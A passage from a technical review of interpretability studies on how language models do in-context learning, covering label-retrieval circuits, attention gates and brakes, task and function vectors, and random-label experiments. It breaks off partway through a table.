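Gao and Gao worked out how these steps fit together in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their account, each label token is a memory entry that holds the identity of the label and the class of the sentence before it. For "The hotel room smelled of damp -> bar", the entry would contain "bar" and the class "bad experiences".

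An attention head's keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. If the keys carry the class and the values carry the label, changing a sentence should affect the output through the keys, and swapping labels should affect it through the values. An experiment on Qwen3-4B tested this by patching the label tokens' keys or values in the eight heads that matched classes most sharply.

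| Change to the prompt | Effect of the change (nats) | Patching keys alone | Patching values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "foo" and "bar" throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Replacing a sentence with another of the same class raised the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depended almost entirely on the sentence's class.

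About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers each attend from a label back to its sentence and add the class to the label's residual stream. None of them accounts for more than 5% of the effect.

At the end of the prompt, the model also needs the class of the query. In Qwen3-4B, two attention heads supply much of this information. Copying their outputs from a prompt with a query of the other class reproduced 40% of the effect of changing the query. In the other two models, the information comes from more heads.

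About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the classes stored at the labels, attend to the labels that match, and copy them. These heads are induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. The outputs of twenty readers accounted for 60% of the effect of moving one sentence to the other class in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B, and about half in Llama-3.2-3B.

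Gao and Gao say the model has many readers partly because each one has a weak output. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. On prompts with rare-word labels, removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that loss, so the removed readers must also carry information that those three lack.

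### The gate

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would often be wrong. When the attention heads that retrieve labels have nothing to copy, they use the first token as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable in a simple case. If a single-layer softmax model has to act only after a trigger, then to reach near-zero error it must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink whenever the trigger is absent.

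A repeated label triggers the circuit. Sixteen heads in the early layers of Qwen3-4B detect that a label has appeared before, and later heads pool this information at the end of the prompt, producing a direction in the residual stream that acts as a gate. When a label has repeated, this direction shifts the readers' attention from the first token to matching labels.

As predicted, adding the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels reduced the share of attention on the first token in one sharp reader from 0.91 to 0.37 and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. The margin rose by only 0.43 nats when the researchers removed the direction from the query vectors of twenty readers, so about a quarter of the gate's effect on the answer went through those readers' queries. The researchers have not identified the routes for the rest.

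The source of the gate signal is also only partly known. The signal was about +18 in prompts with repeated labels and −21 in prompts without them. Removing the sixteen detectors lowered it from +18 to about 0, roughly half of the difference between the two kinds of prompts. In SmolLM3-3B, removing that model's detectors weakened the signal but raised the margin, probably because those heads also do other things. Gao and Gao consider the link between the detectors and the answer established only in Qwen3-4B.

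They also trained small Transformers to see when a gate develops. In four runs, the model learned the task from data in which the right answer was unpredictable unless labels repeated, and it developed a gate every time. It developed no gate in six other runs, where retrieval always worked on the training data. This is good evidence that a gate forms when retrieving without repetition makes the model's predictions worse.

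### One, two and six demonstrations per class

The gate could make accuracy rise sharply with the number of demonstrations. Retrieval was correct about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

More evidence about each class could explain the first increase. But the model also correctly retrieved a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated, which suggests that repetition itself matters. The gate could therefore explain a sudden jump in accuracy differently from the Bayesian account, in which accuracy jumps once there is enough evidence to overcome the prior.

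The model may already favour the right label before it starts answering with labels. Given four demonstrations with four different labels, Qwen3-4B output one of the labels on only 10% of prompts, yet the margin on such prompts averaged 0.24 nats in favour of the right label. Accuracy can then jump because the model starts to answer with a label, even if its preference between the labels changes less.

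The strength of the gate varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B output a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, so the same number of demonstrations may cause a smaller jump in that model. The gate can't explain the jump in Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems between 64 and 128 demonstrations, because those demonstrations were worked solutions without a small set of repeated labels.

### The brakes

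The reader heads attend more to later demonstrations than to earlier ones, which on its own would produce recency bias. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract this bias by lowering the logit of the most recent label in the prompt.

Gao and Gao used one sample of prompts to choose sets of readers and brakes, then removed those heads while running the model on another sample. They compared the effect of removing each set with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

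| Heads removed | Model and shots | Change in margin (nats) | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | Qwen3-4B, 12 shots | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 20 readers | Llama-3.2-3B, 12 shots | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 20 readers | SmolLM3-3B, 4 shots | −1.32 | −0.05 |
| 24 brakes | Qwen3-4B, 12 shots | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 24 brakes | Llama-3.2-3B, 12 shots | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing the brakes nearly tripled the average margin in Qwen3-4B, but it also made the model more dependent on the order of the demonstrations by biasing it toward whichever label came last. Even with the brakes in place, reordering the twelve demonstrations changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

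In Llama-3.2-3B, the readers' importance depended on the number of demonstrations. With six, removing the twenty readers had no detectable effect, but the original margin was only 0.40 nats, so a small effect would have been hard to see. Removing the brakes still raised the margin by 0.57 nats.

### A formula for attention to matching labels

A reader's attention is a softmax over positions, so a short formula should describe how much of it goes to matching labels:

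m = n_m·e^L / (n_m·e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink))

- m is the share of the head's attention that goes to labels whose class matches the query.
- n_m is the number of those matching labels.
- N is the total number of demonstrations.
- L is the attention score of a matching label. The score of a non-matching label is set at zero, so each one adds e⁰ = 1 to the total.
- L_sink is the score of the first token.
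- n_rest is the combined contribution of all other positions.

L, L_sink and n_rest are constants for each head, estimated from data. L_sink and n_rest appear only as a sum, so the data determine only L and that sum.

A made-up head with e^L = 5 gives a matching label five times as much attention as a non-matching one. If n_rest + e^(L_sink) = 20 and each of two classes has six demonstrations, then n_m = 6 and N = 12, so m = 30 / (30 + 6 + 20) = 0.54. The formula gives the following shares for other numbers of demonstrations.

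| Demonstrations per class | Matching labels | Non-matching labels | First token and other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The share of attention on matching labels rises quickly, then levels off towards 5/6. Some saturation therefore follows from the softmax alone, as labels take up attention that previously went elsewhere. The ceiling is lower with more classes because a smaller fraction of the labels match, and for six equally common classes it would be 5/10.

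Gao and Gao estimated the constants on twelve-shot prompts with two to six classes. The formula matched the measured shares to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. A tolerance of 0.1 is loose for the many heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels.

As a harder test, the researchers used the same constants to predict attention in prompts with one demonstration per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B. They then predicted attention in eighteen-shot prompts, having decided in advance that a median error below 0.07 would count as success. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the predicted share was too high for more than nine in ten heads.

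The formula implies that extra labels draw attention away from the first token, as in the last column of the table, but in the models the first token kept its share. The sharpest label-reading heads in Qwen3-4B gave it 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention at both prompt lengths. The total on matching labels hardly changed either. One head gave them 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so the average share per label fell from 0.030 to 0.021. Each head seems to split a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are. Gao and Gao don't know why this amount stays nearly fixed.

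### Does this explain saturation?

A fixed attention budget would make extra demonstrations less useful. If a head gives "bar" labels 0.18 of its attention in total, however many there are, nine of them contribute about as much to the answer as six. Once the head is active and using that full share, more demonstrations can't increase the margin much through it unless they change what it copies or how well it matches.

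This is a plausible cause of saturation, but the evidence comes only from comparing twelve demonstrations with eighteen, with at most nine per class. On Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving up to 50 to 70 demonstrations per intent. If its heads also have fixed budgets, the later gains must have come from something else. A larger set may contain demonstrations closer to the query. The model may also represent each sentence better after reading more of them, as Cho and colleagues found when they compared its internal vectors with those of a separate text-embedding model.

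They propose a different explanation for saturation, which is that new demonstrations tend to resemble earlier ones and so add little that could change which labels match. When they plotted the label tokens' vectors for one film-review prompt, the second demonstration changed the pattern of attention a lot, but the sixteenth changed it very little. Similarity between demonstrations could have this effect whether or not each head has a fixed budget, and a single prompt can't show how common the effect is.

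*MIR-Bench* (2025) tested whether repeated demonstrations work as well as new ones. Models had to infer patterns from examples, and the researchers expanded an original set of sixteen to as many as 2,048 by either adding new examples or repeating the originals. New examples gave better results for most models, but their advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The researchers conclude that performance levels off because models get distracted when they have to combine too much information, not because they fail to retrieve it. The test compared only the models' answers, so it can't rule out fixed attention budgets as the reason extra examples stopped helping.

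Attention can also become too diluted. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies this as a cause of failure when a model must find a relevant document among very many others. If the relevant item gets 100 times as much weight as each irrelevant one, its share is 100/199, or about 0.50, among 100 items, but 100/10,099, or about 0.01, among 10,000. One remedy multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest. Dilution matters less for two-class labelling, because about half of any added demonstrations match the query, but it could matter more when only a few demonstrations are relevant.

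### What the circuit covers

Gao and Gao established most of the circuit using two-class labelling tasks with short sentences and up to twelve demonstrations. They found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but did not study larger models, long answers or tasks with many classes. When labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", the part of the margin that reflects their meaning comes mostly from outside the circuit.

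The readers and brakes identified first also could not reproduce the full answer on their own. When the researchers kept 79 heads at the final position of Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all others there, about 60% of the margin remained. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, partly because many of the excluded heads acted as brakes. Both tests left every earlier position intact, so they show that these heads can retrieve a label from the memory, but not whether they can build that memory.

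The researchers found no step that looked like gradient descent. This is at most weak evidence against the learning view, because their tasks need only a lookup. The two views can also be hard to tell apart in a single layer. In von Oswald's construction, the first gradient step from a weight of zero is a form of retrieval, because it weights each demonstration's output by how similar its input is to the query.

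Retrieval also depends on whether the model represents the relevant class. The models never learned to label words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, by their third letter, or by rules about digits. A linear probe could not read any of these classes from the final position. Writing a usable class signal into both the matching labels and the query raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%, but writing it into only one of them had almost no effect.

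## The task-vector view: demonstrations are summed into one direction

A capable model continues "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Corn ->" with "Yellow", which it can't have retrieved from the prompt because neither demonstration contains it. On the task-vector view, the model condenses the demonstrations into a single vector that represents the task, in this case naming a food's colour. Later layers then apply the task to the query without needing the demonstrations again.

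### Moving a task to another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this idea by moving such a vector into a prompt with no demonstrations:

1. Give the model the demonstrations and a dummy query: "Apple -> Red, Lime -> Green, Plum ->".
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow, partway up the model.
3. Run the model on "Corn ->" alone. At the same layer, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector.
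4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the output is "Yellow", the vector carried the task.

The dummy query is needed because the last arrow can attend to the query as well as the demonstrations, so a vector saved from a prompt with corn as the query might already contain the answer.

Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their accuracy with demonstrations when given the transplanted vector instead, compared with 10 to 20% without it. These vectors come close to the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a vector as successfully formed if it performs better than the prompt without demonstrations and nearly as well as the prompt with them.

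Hendel and colleagues also injected a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet ("a -> b") and the vector came from a capitalisation task ("a -> A"), the model capitalised 77% of the queries. But the injection also erased everything the last position had gathered from the demonstrations up to that layer, so the result shows that later layers take little directly from the demonstrations, but not how the earlier layers build the vector.

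### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that write the task into the residual stream. For antonyms in GPT-J, the procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts of antonym pairs, such as "hot -> cold, up -> down", and record each head's average output at the last token.
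2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot -> down, up -> cold", so that the demonstrations no longer show the task.
3. In a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right antonym rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the ten heads (out of 448) with the largest average effect.
5. Add together those ten heads' average outputs on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
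6. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, such as "big ->", about a third of the way up the model.

Across six tasks, adding function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average residual stream instead raised it only to 9.5%, so choosing specific heads made a large difference. In Llama 2 70B, vectors built from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

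The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like 'When I think of the word "big", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

The vector specifies the task, and later layers compute the answer. Adding a fixed vector could not by itself turn every word into its antonym. If adding v turned "big" into "small", adding it again would have to turn "small" back into "big", which is possible only if v is zero. As expected, the vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, with few layers left to compute the answer.

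Researchers now use "task vector" and "function vector" almost interchangeably, although Hendel's method replaces the whole residual stream at one position and Todd's adds the output of a few attention heads. Many studies also average the vector over prompts. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), for example, uses 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each to extract a vector. Such an average can't show how the demonstrations in a single prompt combine.

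### Enriching the demonstrations, then collecting them

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how information moves between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B. One of its five tasks is to name a country's capital. In the simplest account, each capital's position takes in information from its own country but not from the other demonstrations, and the last token then collects information from all the capitals.

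To test whether this is enough, Bakalova and colleagues cut all the other connections from one position to another. They replaced the keys and values passed along these connections, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt of random words. They then restored some of the connections between demonstrations. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Intact model | Demonstrations kept separate | Some links restored |
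|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Separate demonstrations are nearly enough for copying and the past tense, but not for capitals or capitalisation. Adding more demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, since accuracy on capitals without the links was 0.40 with three and 0.41 with ten. A larger model can help. In Gemma-2 27B, accuracy with separate demonstrations was 0.80 on capitals, close to the intact model's 0.89, but only 0.34 on capitalisation.

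Information moves between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the model and reaches the last token mostly in the middle and upper layers. The model therefore seems to work in two stages, first enriching each demonstration with information from earlier ones (contextualization) and then combining the demonstrations at the last token (aggregation). The heads that Todd's method identifies belong mostly to the second stage.

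Bakalova and colleagues next changed the information that passed along each link. The model stayed accurate when the last token received information from different but correct country-capital pairs, but failed when the pairs were mismatched, such as France with London. The last token therefore collects the relation between input and output, regardless of the particular words. The links between demonstrations mainly carry the kind of input and output, such as countries and cities.

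Another test gave the heads keys or query vectors from other prompts for the same task. If heads chose demonstrations by their similarity to the query, as the retrieval view holds, this should have disrupted their choice, but accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. The result differs from those of Cho and colleagues and of Gao and Gao, probably because they studied classification, where only some of the labels in the prompt are right for the query, whereas every demonstration in a list of capitals illustrates the same rule.

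### When some demonstrations fit two tasks

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so "put -> put" could be an example of either the past tense or copying. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the intact model gave the right past tense 95% of the time. With the demonstrations kept separate, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the query. Restoring a larger set of links raised accuracy to 90%.

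The links might help because the ambiguous demonstrations pick up the right task from the clear ones, or because the clear ones change in response to the ambiguous ones. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token received from each group.

| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| The seven ambiguous ones | Prompts with only ambiguous demonstrations | 0.90 |
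| The seven ambiguous ones | Prompts with only clear demonstrations | 0.94 |
| The three clear ones | Prompts with only ambiguous demonstrations | 0.02 |
| The three clear ones | Prompts with only clear demonstrations | 0.46 |

The last row supports the second explanation. The replacements were also clear, but they came from unambiguous prompts and often failed to outweigh the other seven demonstrations. A clear demonstration seems to become more effective when the model processes it alongside ambiguous ones.

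### One vector per demonstration

Some of the same researchers then asked how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They extracted a function vector from each prompt by adding the outputs of the chosen heads at the last token, without averaging over prompts.

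To get a vector for one demonstration, they masked the model's attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then looked for a weighted sum of these vectors that would reconstruct the full one. For a three-shot prompt, the sum is

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + error

Here v is the function vector of the whole prompt, v₁ to v₃ are the vectors of the three demonstrations, and the w's are weights. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the ones in this made-up example have two. The first number is the strength of the task, and the second is a quirk of the particular demonstration. If the vectors are (1.0, 0.3), (0.8, −0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is (0.89, 0.02), so the task component stays large while the quirks nearly cancel.

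Wang and colleagues fitted one set of weights to a batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt. On Gemma-2 2B with three and five shots, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector was at least 0.925 on every task. The average R², the share of the variation in the real vector that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875.

An attention head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but a single set of weights needn't fit every prompt well, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt and can change when part of it is masked. As a check, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from the demonstrations of other prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and only the remainder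 is evidence that each demonstration makes its own contribution.

Wang and colleagues' slides for the paper report that the reconstructed vectors also recovered at least 97% of the real vectors' accuracy when injected into prompts without demonstrations. This confirms that the sum contains the task, but vectors built from the wrong prompts might also do well on this test, since they point in mostly the same direction.

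Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with 20 shots on two tasks. In the results below, the demonstrations could attend to one another as usual.

| Model and task | Cosine similarity | R² | Injection accuracy relative to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, capitals | 0.918 | 0.838 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ambiguous past tense | 0.874 | 0.756 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 9B, capitals | 0.846 | 0.694 | 1.12 |
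| Gemma-2 9B, ambiguous past tense | 0.910 | 0.812 | 0.82 |

The sum still works fairly well, but two of the R² values are no higher than those for mismatched demonstrations in the earlier check. Additivity is therefore well supported for three to five demonstrations but less certain for 20, and extending it to hundreds would be a guess.

### How the weights change

Contextualization changes how much each demonstration counts. The table gives the normalised weights for five-shot prompts in Gemma-2 2B. The weights in each row add up to between 1.13 and 1.16. In the "isolated" rows, the demonstrations could not attend to one another. In the ambiguous prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations were clear.

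| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When demonstrations are isolated, later ones carry more weight. In the intact model, this recency effect disappears for the capitals task, and the two clear demonstrations in the ambiguous prompts carry about 77% of the total weight, compared with 46% when isolated. In the paper's full table, two other tasks under different conditions have the same five weights to four decimal places, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

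The heads' attention changes in a similar way, and for ordinary prompts the change depends on the number of shots. Wang and colleagues calculated the centre of attention, the average position of the demonstrations weighted by the attention they receive. If every demonstration received equal attention, the centre would be 2 with three shots, 3 with five and 5.5 with ten. Each cell below gives the centre first with isolated demonstrations, then in the intact model.

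| Task | 3 shots | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 2.18 → 2.16 | 3.28 → 3.08 | 5.98 → 5.44 |
| Person to sport | 2.03 → 2.12 | 3.13 → 3.07 | 6.05 → 5.39 |
| Park to country | 2.05 → 2.11 | 3.10 → 3.12 | 5.89 → 5.58 |
| Present to past tense | 2.10 → 2.20 | 3.21 → 3.15 | 5.99 → 5.47 |
| English to French | 2.09 → 2.21 | 3.19 → 3.30 | 6.04 → 5.91 |

With three shots, contextualization shifts attention slightly toward later demonstrations on four of the five tasks. With ten, it shifts attention toward earlier demonstrations on all five, and on most of them attention ends up spread nearly evenly. So in longer prompts, contextualization mainly counteracts the heads' bias toward recent demonstrations.

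In ambiguous prompts, attention concentrates on the demonstrations that identify the task. With ten shots of the ambiguous past-tense task, the three clear demonstrations received 32% of the heads' attention when isolated and 61% in the intact model. The heads slightly favour clear demonstrations even in isolation. This preference comes from the keys, since it disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous demonstrations keys from clear ones.

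This concentration doesn't seem to grow with the number of shots. Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly the heads spread their attention, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Averaged over the five ambiguous tasks, contextualization lowered this score by about 0.12 with three shots and 0.07 with ten.

### Where attention goes and what it carries

Contextualization could improve the function vector by directing attention to better demonstrations or by changing what the heads copy from them. Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, from either the intact model or the isolated one, and did the same for the values, which determine what the heads copy. They tested all four combinations by injecting the resulting vectors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the injection accuracies are as follows.

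| | Isolated values | Intact values |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated queries and keys | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Intact queries and keys | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Intact queries and keys add 0.20 in one column and 0.25 in the other, an average of 0.225. Intact values add 0.05 in one row and 0.10 in the other, an average of 0.075. The averages sum to the total gain of 0.30, so each is a fair measure of that component's contribution.

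Wang and colleagues repeated this for every combination of model, task and shot count, using two arrangements of each ambiguous prompt. They counted a share of at least 0.05 as an improvement.

| Prompts | Direction only | Content only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (180 settings) | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 |
| Ordinary (90 settings) | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 |

In ambiguous prompts, better-directed attention helped in 146 of 180 settings. Changed content helped in 56, and in nearly all of those, better-directed attention helped too. In ordinary prompts, contextualization made little difference to the vector more than half the time.

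The two tests measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the large drop that Bakalova and colleagues found on capitals. Bakalova's cuts also prevented the query from absorbing information from the demonstrations, and some of the removed links affected the answer through the query. Wang's test always injects the vector into a prompt where the query stands alone.

The content changes more in longer prompts. With attention held fixed, the vectors built from isolated and intact values usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 on ordinary tasks with three shots, but the similarity fell with five and ten shots. These changes sometimes improved the vector and sometimes made it worse.

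Wang and colleagues also tested what guides the attention by recomputing the last token's query vector after changing part of the prompt, with everything else left unchanged. In one example from the slides, changing the final query lowered injection accuracy from 0.52 to 0.39, and substituting demonstrations of an unrelated task lowered it to 0.19. The demonstrations mattered more than the final query on most ambiguous tasks, but the final query mattered more on capitalisation. The demonstrations therefore help determine which of them receive attention, whereas in the retrieval view this depends on their similarity to the query.

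### More demonstrations, steadier vectors

If the function vector is roughly an average over demonstrations, it should become more stable as their number grows. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Compression to Expansion* on simple tasks with letters and lists, mainly in a 7-billion-parameter coding model. They compared vectors from many prompts for the same task, using the middle layer where these vectors were closest together relative to the distance between tasks.

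The vectors for each task became more alike as the number of demonstrations, K, grew. Their variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, as it would for an average of K independent vectors. At that rate, going from one demonstration to ten removes 90% of the initial variance, and going from ten to a hundred removes another 9%.

The average vector for each task also moved away from its starting point without demonstrations and towards a limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that a simplified attention layer would produce this movement:

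average vector = λ × (vector with no demonstrations) + (1 − λ) × (limit)

The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/K. For example, if the starting point counts as much as two demonstrations, λ is 2/(2 + K), which is 0.5 with two demonstrations, 0.17 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred.

Vectors from longer prompts also gave higher accuracy when injected. Averaging is a plausible cause of saturation, because each new demonstration changes the average less than the one before. But averaging doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes falls. The vector also isn't a simple average, since spoiling a late demonstration damaged it more than spoiling an early one.

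In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a vector helps when the new prompt has its own demonstrations. They took vectors from ten-shot prompts in Llama-13B and injected them into prompts with up to four demonstrations.

| Demonstrations in the new prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 72.3% |
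| 2 | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 84.7% |

On average, the vector alone helped about as much as two demonstrations, even though it came from ten. Its benefit shrank from 62 points to 3 as the prompt contained more of the same information.

### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Dong and colleagues propose that an injected vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the originals. If so, it should fail on some tasks that the full set of demonstrations can teach. They tested tasks that map in both directions, such as "a -> A, B -> b", where the model has to swap the case of each letter.

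The argument uses linear attention, in which a model can learn only a rank-one function from one demonstration. Such a function maps every input to a multiple of the same vector. If it swaps x and y, both must be multiples of that vector, and therefore of each other. Applying it twice must also return x, so y must equal x or −x.

The table compares ten demonstrations with an injected vector in Llama-7B. Each cell gives the accuracy with demonstrations, then with the vector.

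| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| "Go" and "going" | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |

The vector worked for each direction alone but not when the prompt mixed the two. On the letter task, it usually produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. The comparison is less clear for French, where the model often failed even with the full demonstrations.

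The antonym task also maps words in both directions, yet the vector scored 0.73 on it, against 0.83 with demonstrations. Dong and colleagues explain this as the case where y = −x. But a real model has many non-linear layers after the injection, so the rank-one limit may not apply exactly. A simpler possibility is that the model already treats "give the opposite" as one task that a vector can specify, but treats changing to upper case and changing to lower case as two tasks. The failures are solid evidence that a single vector loses something, but weaker evidence for the rank-one explanation.

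The researchers also tried injecting a different vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt. With four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on the two-way tasks to 72.5%, from 70.4% with one vector.

Task vectors also work poorly on some tasks that don't run both ways. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from ten-shot prompts about negated sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The vectors for finding the negating word worked on up to 90% of the queries that GPT-J could answer with demonstrations, and up to 80% for Qwen3-4B. The vectors for finding the part of the sentence that the negation applies to worked on between 0 and 50%. Long answers can't fully explain the poor results, because the vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of that part.

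## Do the demonstrated labels matter?

A demonstration such as "The parcel arrived in pieces -> negative" shows a model the task's format, which is a short sentence, an arrow and a sentiment word. It also pairs that sentence with a label. On the learning and retrieval views, wrong pairings should lead to wrong answers, because the model fits or copies the labels it is shown. Wrong pairings could do little harm on the Bayesian view, because the model might identify a familiar task from the sentences and the list of labels alone. Since 2022, researchers have tried to distinguish these views by changing only the labels in the prompt.

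### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) replaced every demonstration's label with one chosen at random from the task's labels. With two classes, about half the labels are still right by chance, but the prompt no longer shows which label goes with which kind of input. The paper tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, mostly with 16 demonstrations.

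Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. With every label wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. With the labels removed, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. They wrote that if learning means picking up the link between input and label, their findings suggest that language models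 do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. On many of the classification datasets, GPT-2 and GPT-J did no better than guessing when they predicted labels directly, even when all the labels were correct, so random labels could hardly make them worse. Averaging across datasets also hid some large effects, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news.

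### Differences between datasets

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations for each of 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. On average, making one more percentage point of the labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the latter on a hate-speech dataset. The datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones on which the models performed very poorly.

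They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

label effect = (correct − random) / (correct − none)

The label effect is the accuracy gained by using correct labels instead of random ones, divided by the accuracy gained by using correctly labelled demonstrations instead of none. If accuracy is 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 55% with no demonstrations, the label effect is 10/25, or 0.4. Both the slope and this ratio rose as Yoo and colleagues went from one demonstration to 16. Both also rose with model size up to about six billion parameters, then levelled off.

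Min and colleagues found that the effect of labels did not grow with the number of demonstrations. However, one of the two models in that test was MetaICL, which had extra training on prompts full of demonstrations and was the least sensitive to labels of all their models.

Some of the slope comes from majority-label bias. In the hate-speech data one class is much more common, so replacing correct labels with wrong ones also changes which label the model is biased towards. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on imbalanced datasets like this one, the average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so the pairing of inputs with labels matters too.

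### Probabilities show more than accuracy

In 2023, Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test with every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt, and recorded log-probabilities as well as accuracy. The table shows how much random labels lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats, at the longest prompt length.

| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Does one sentence imply another? |
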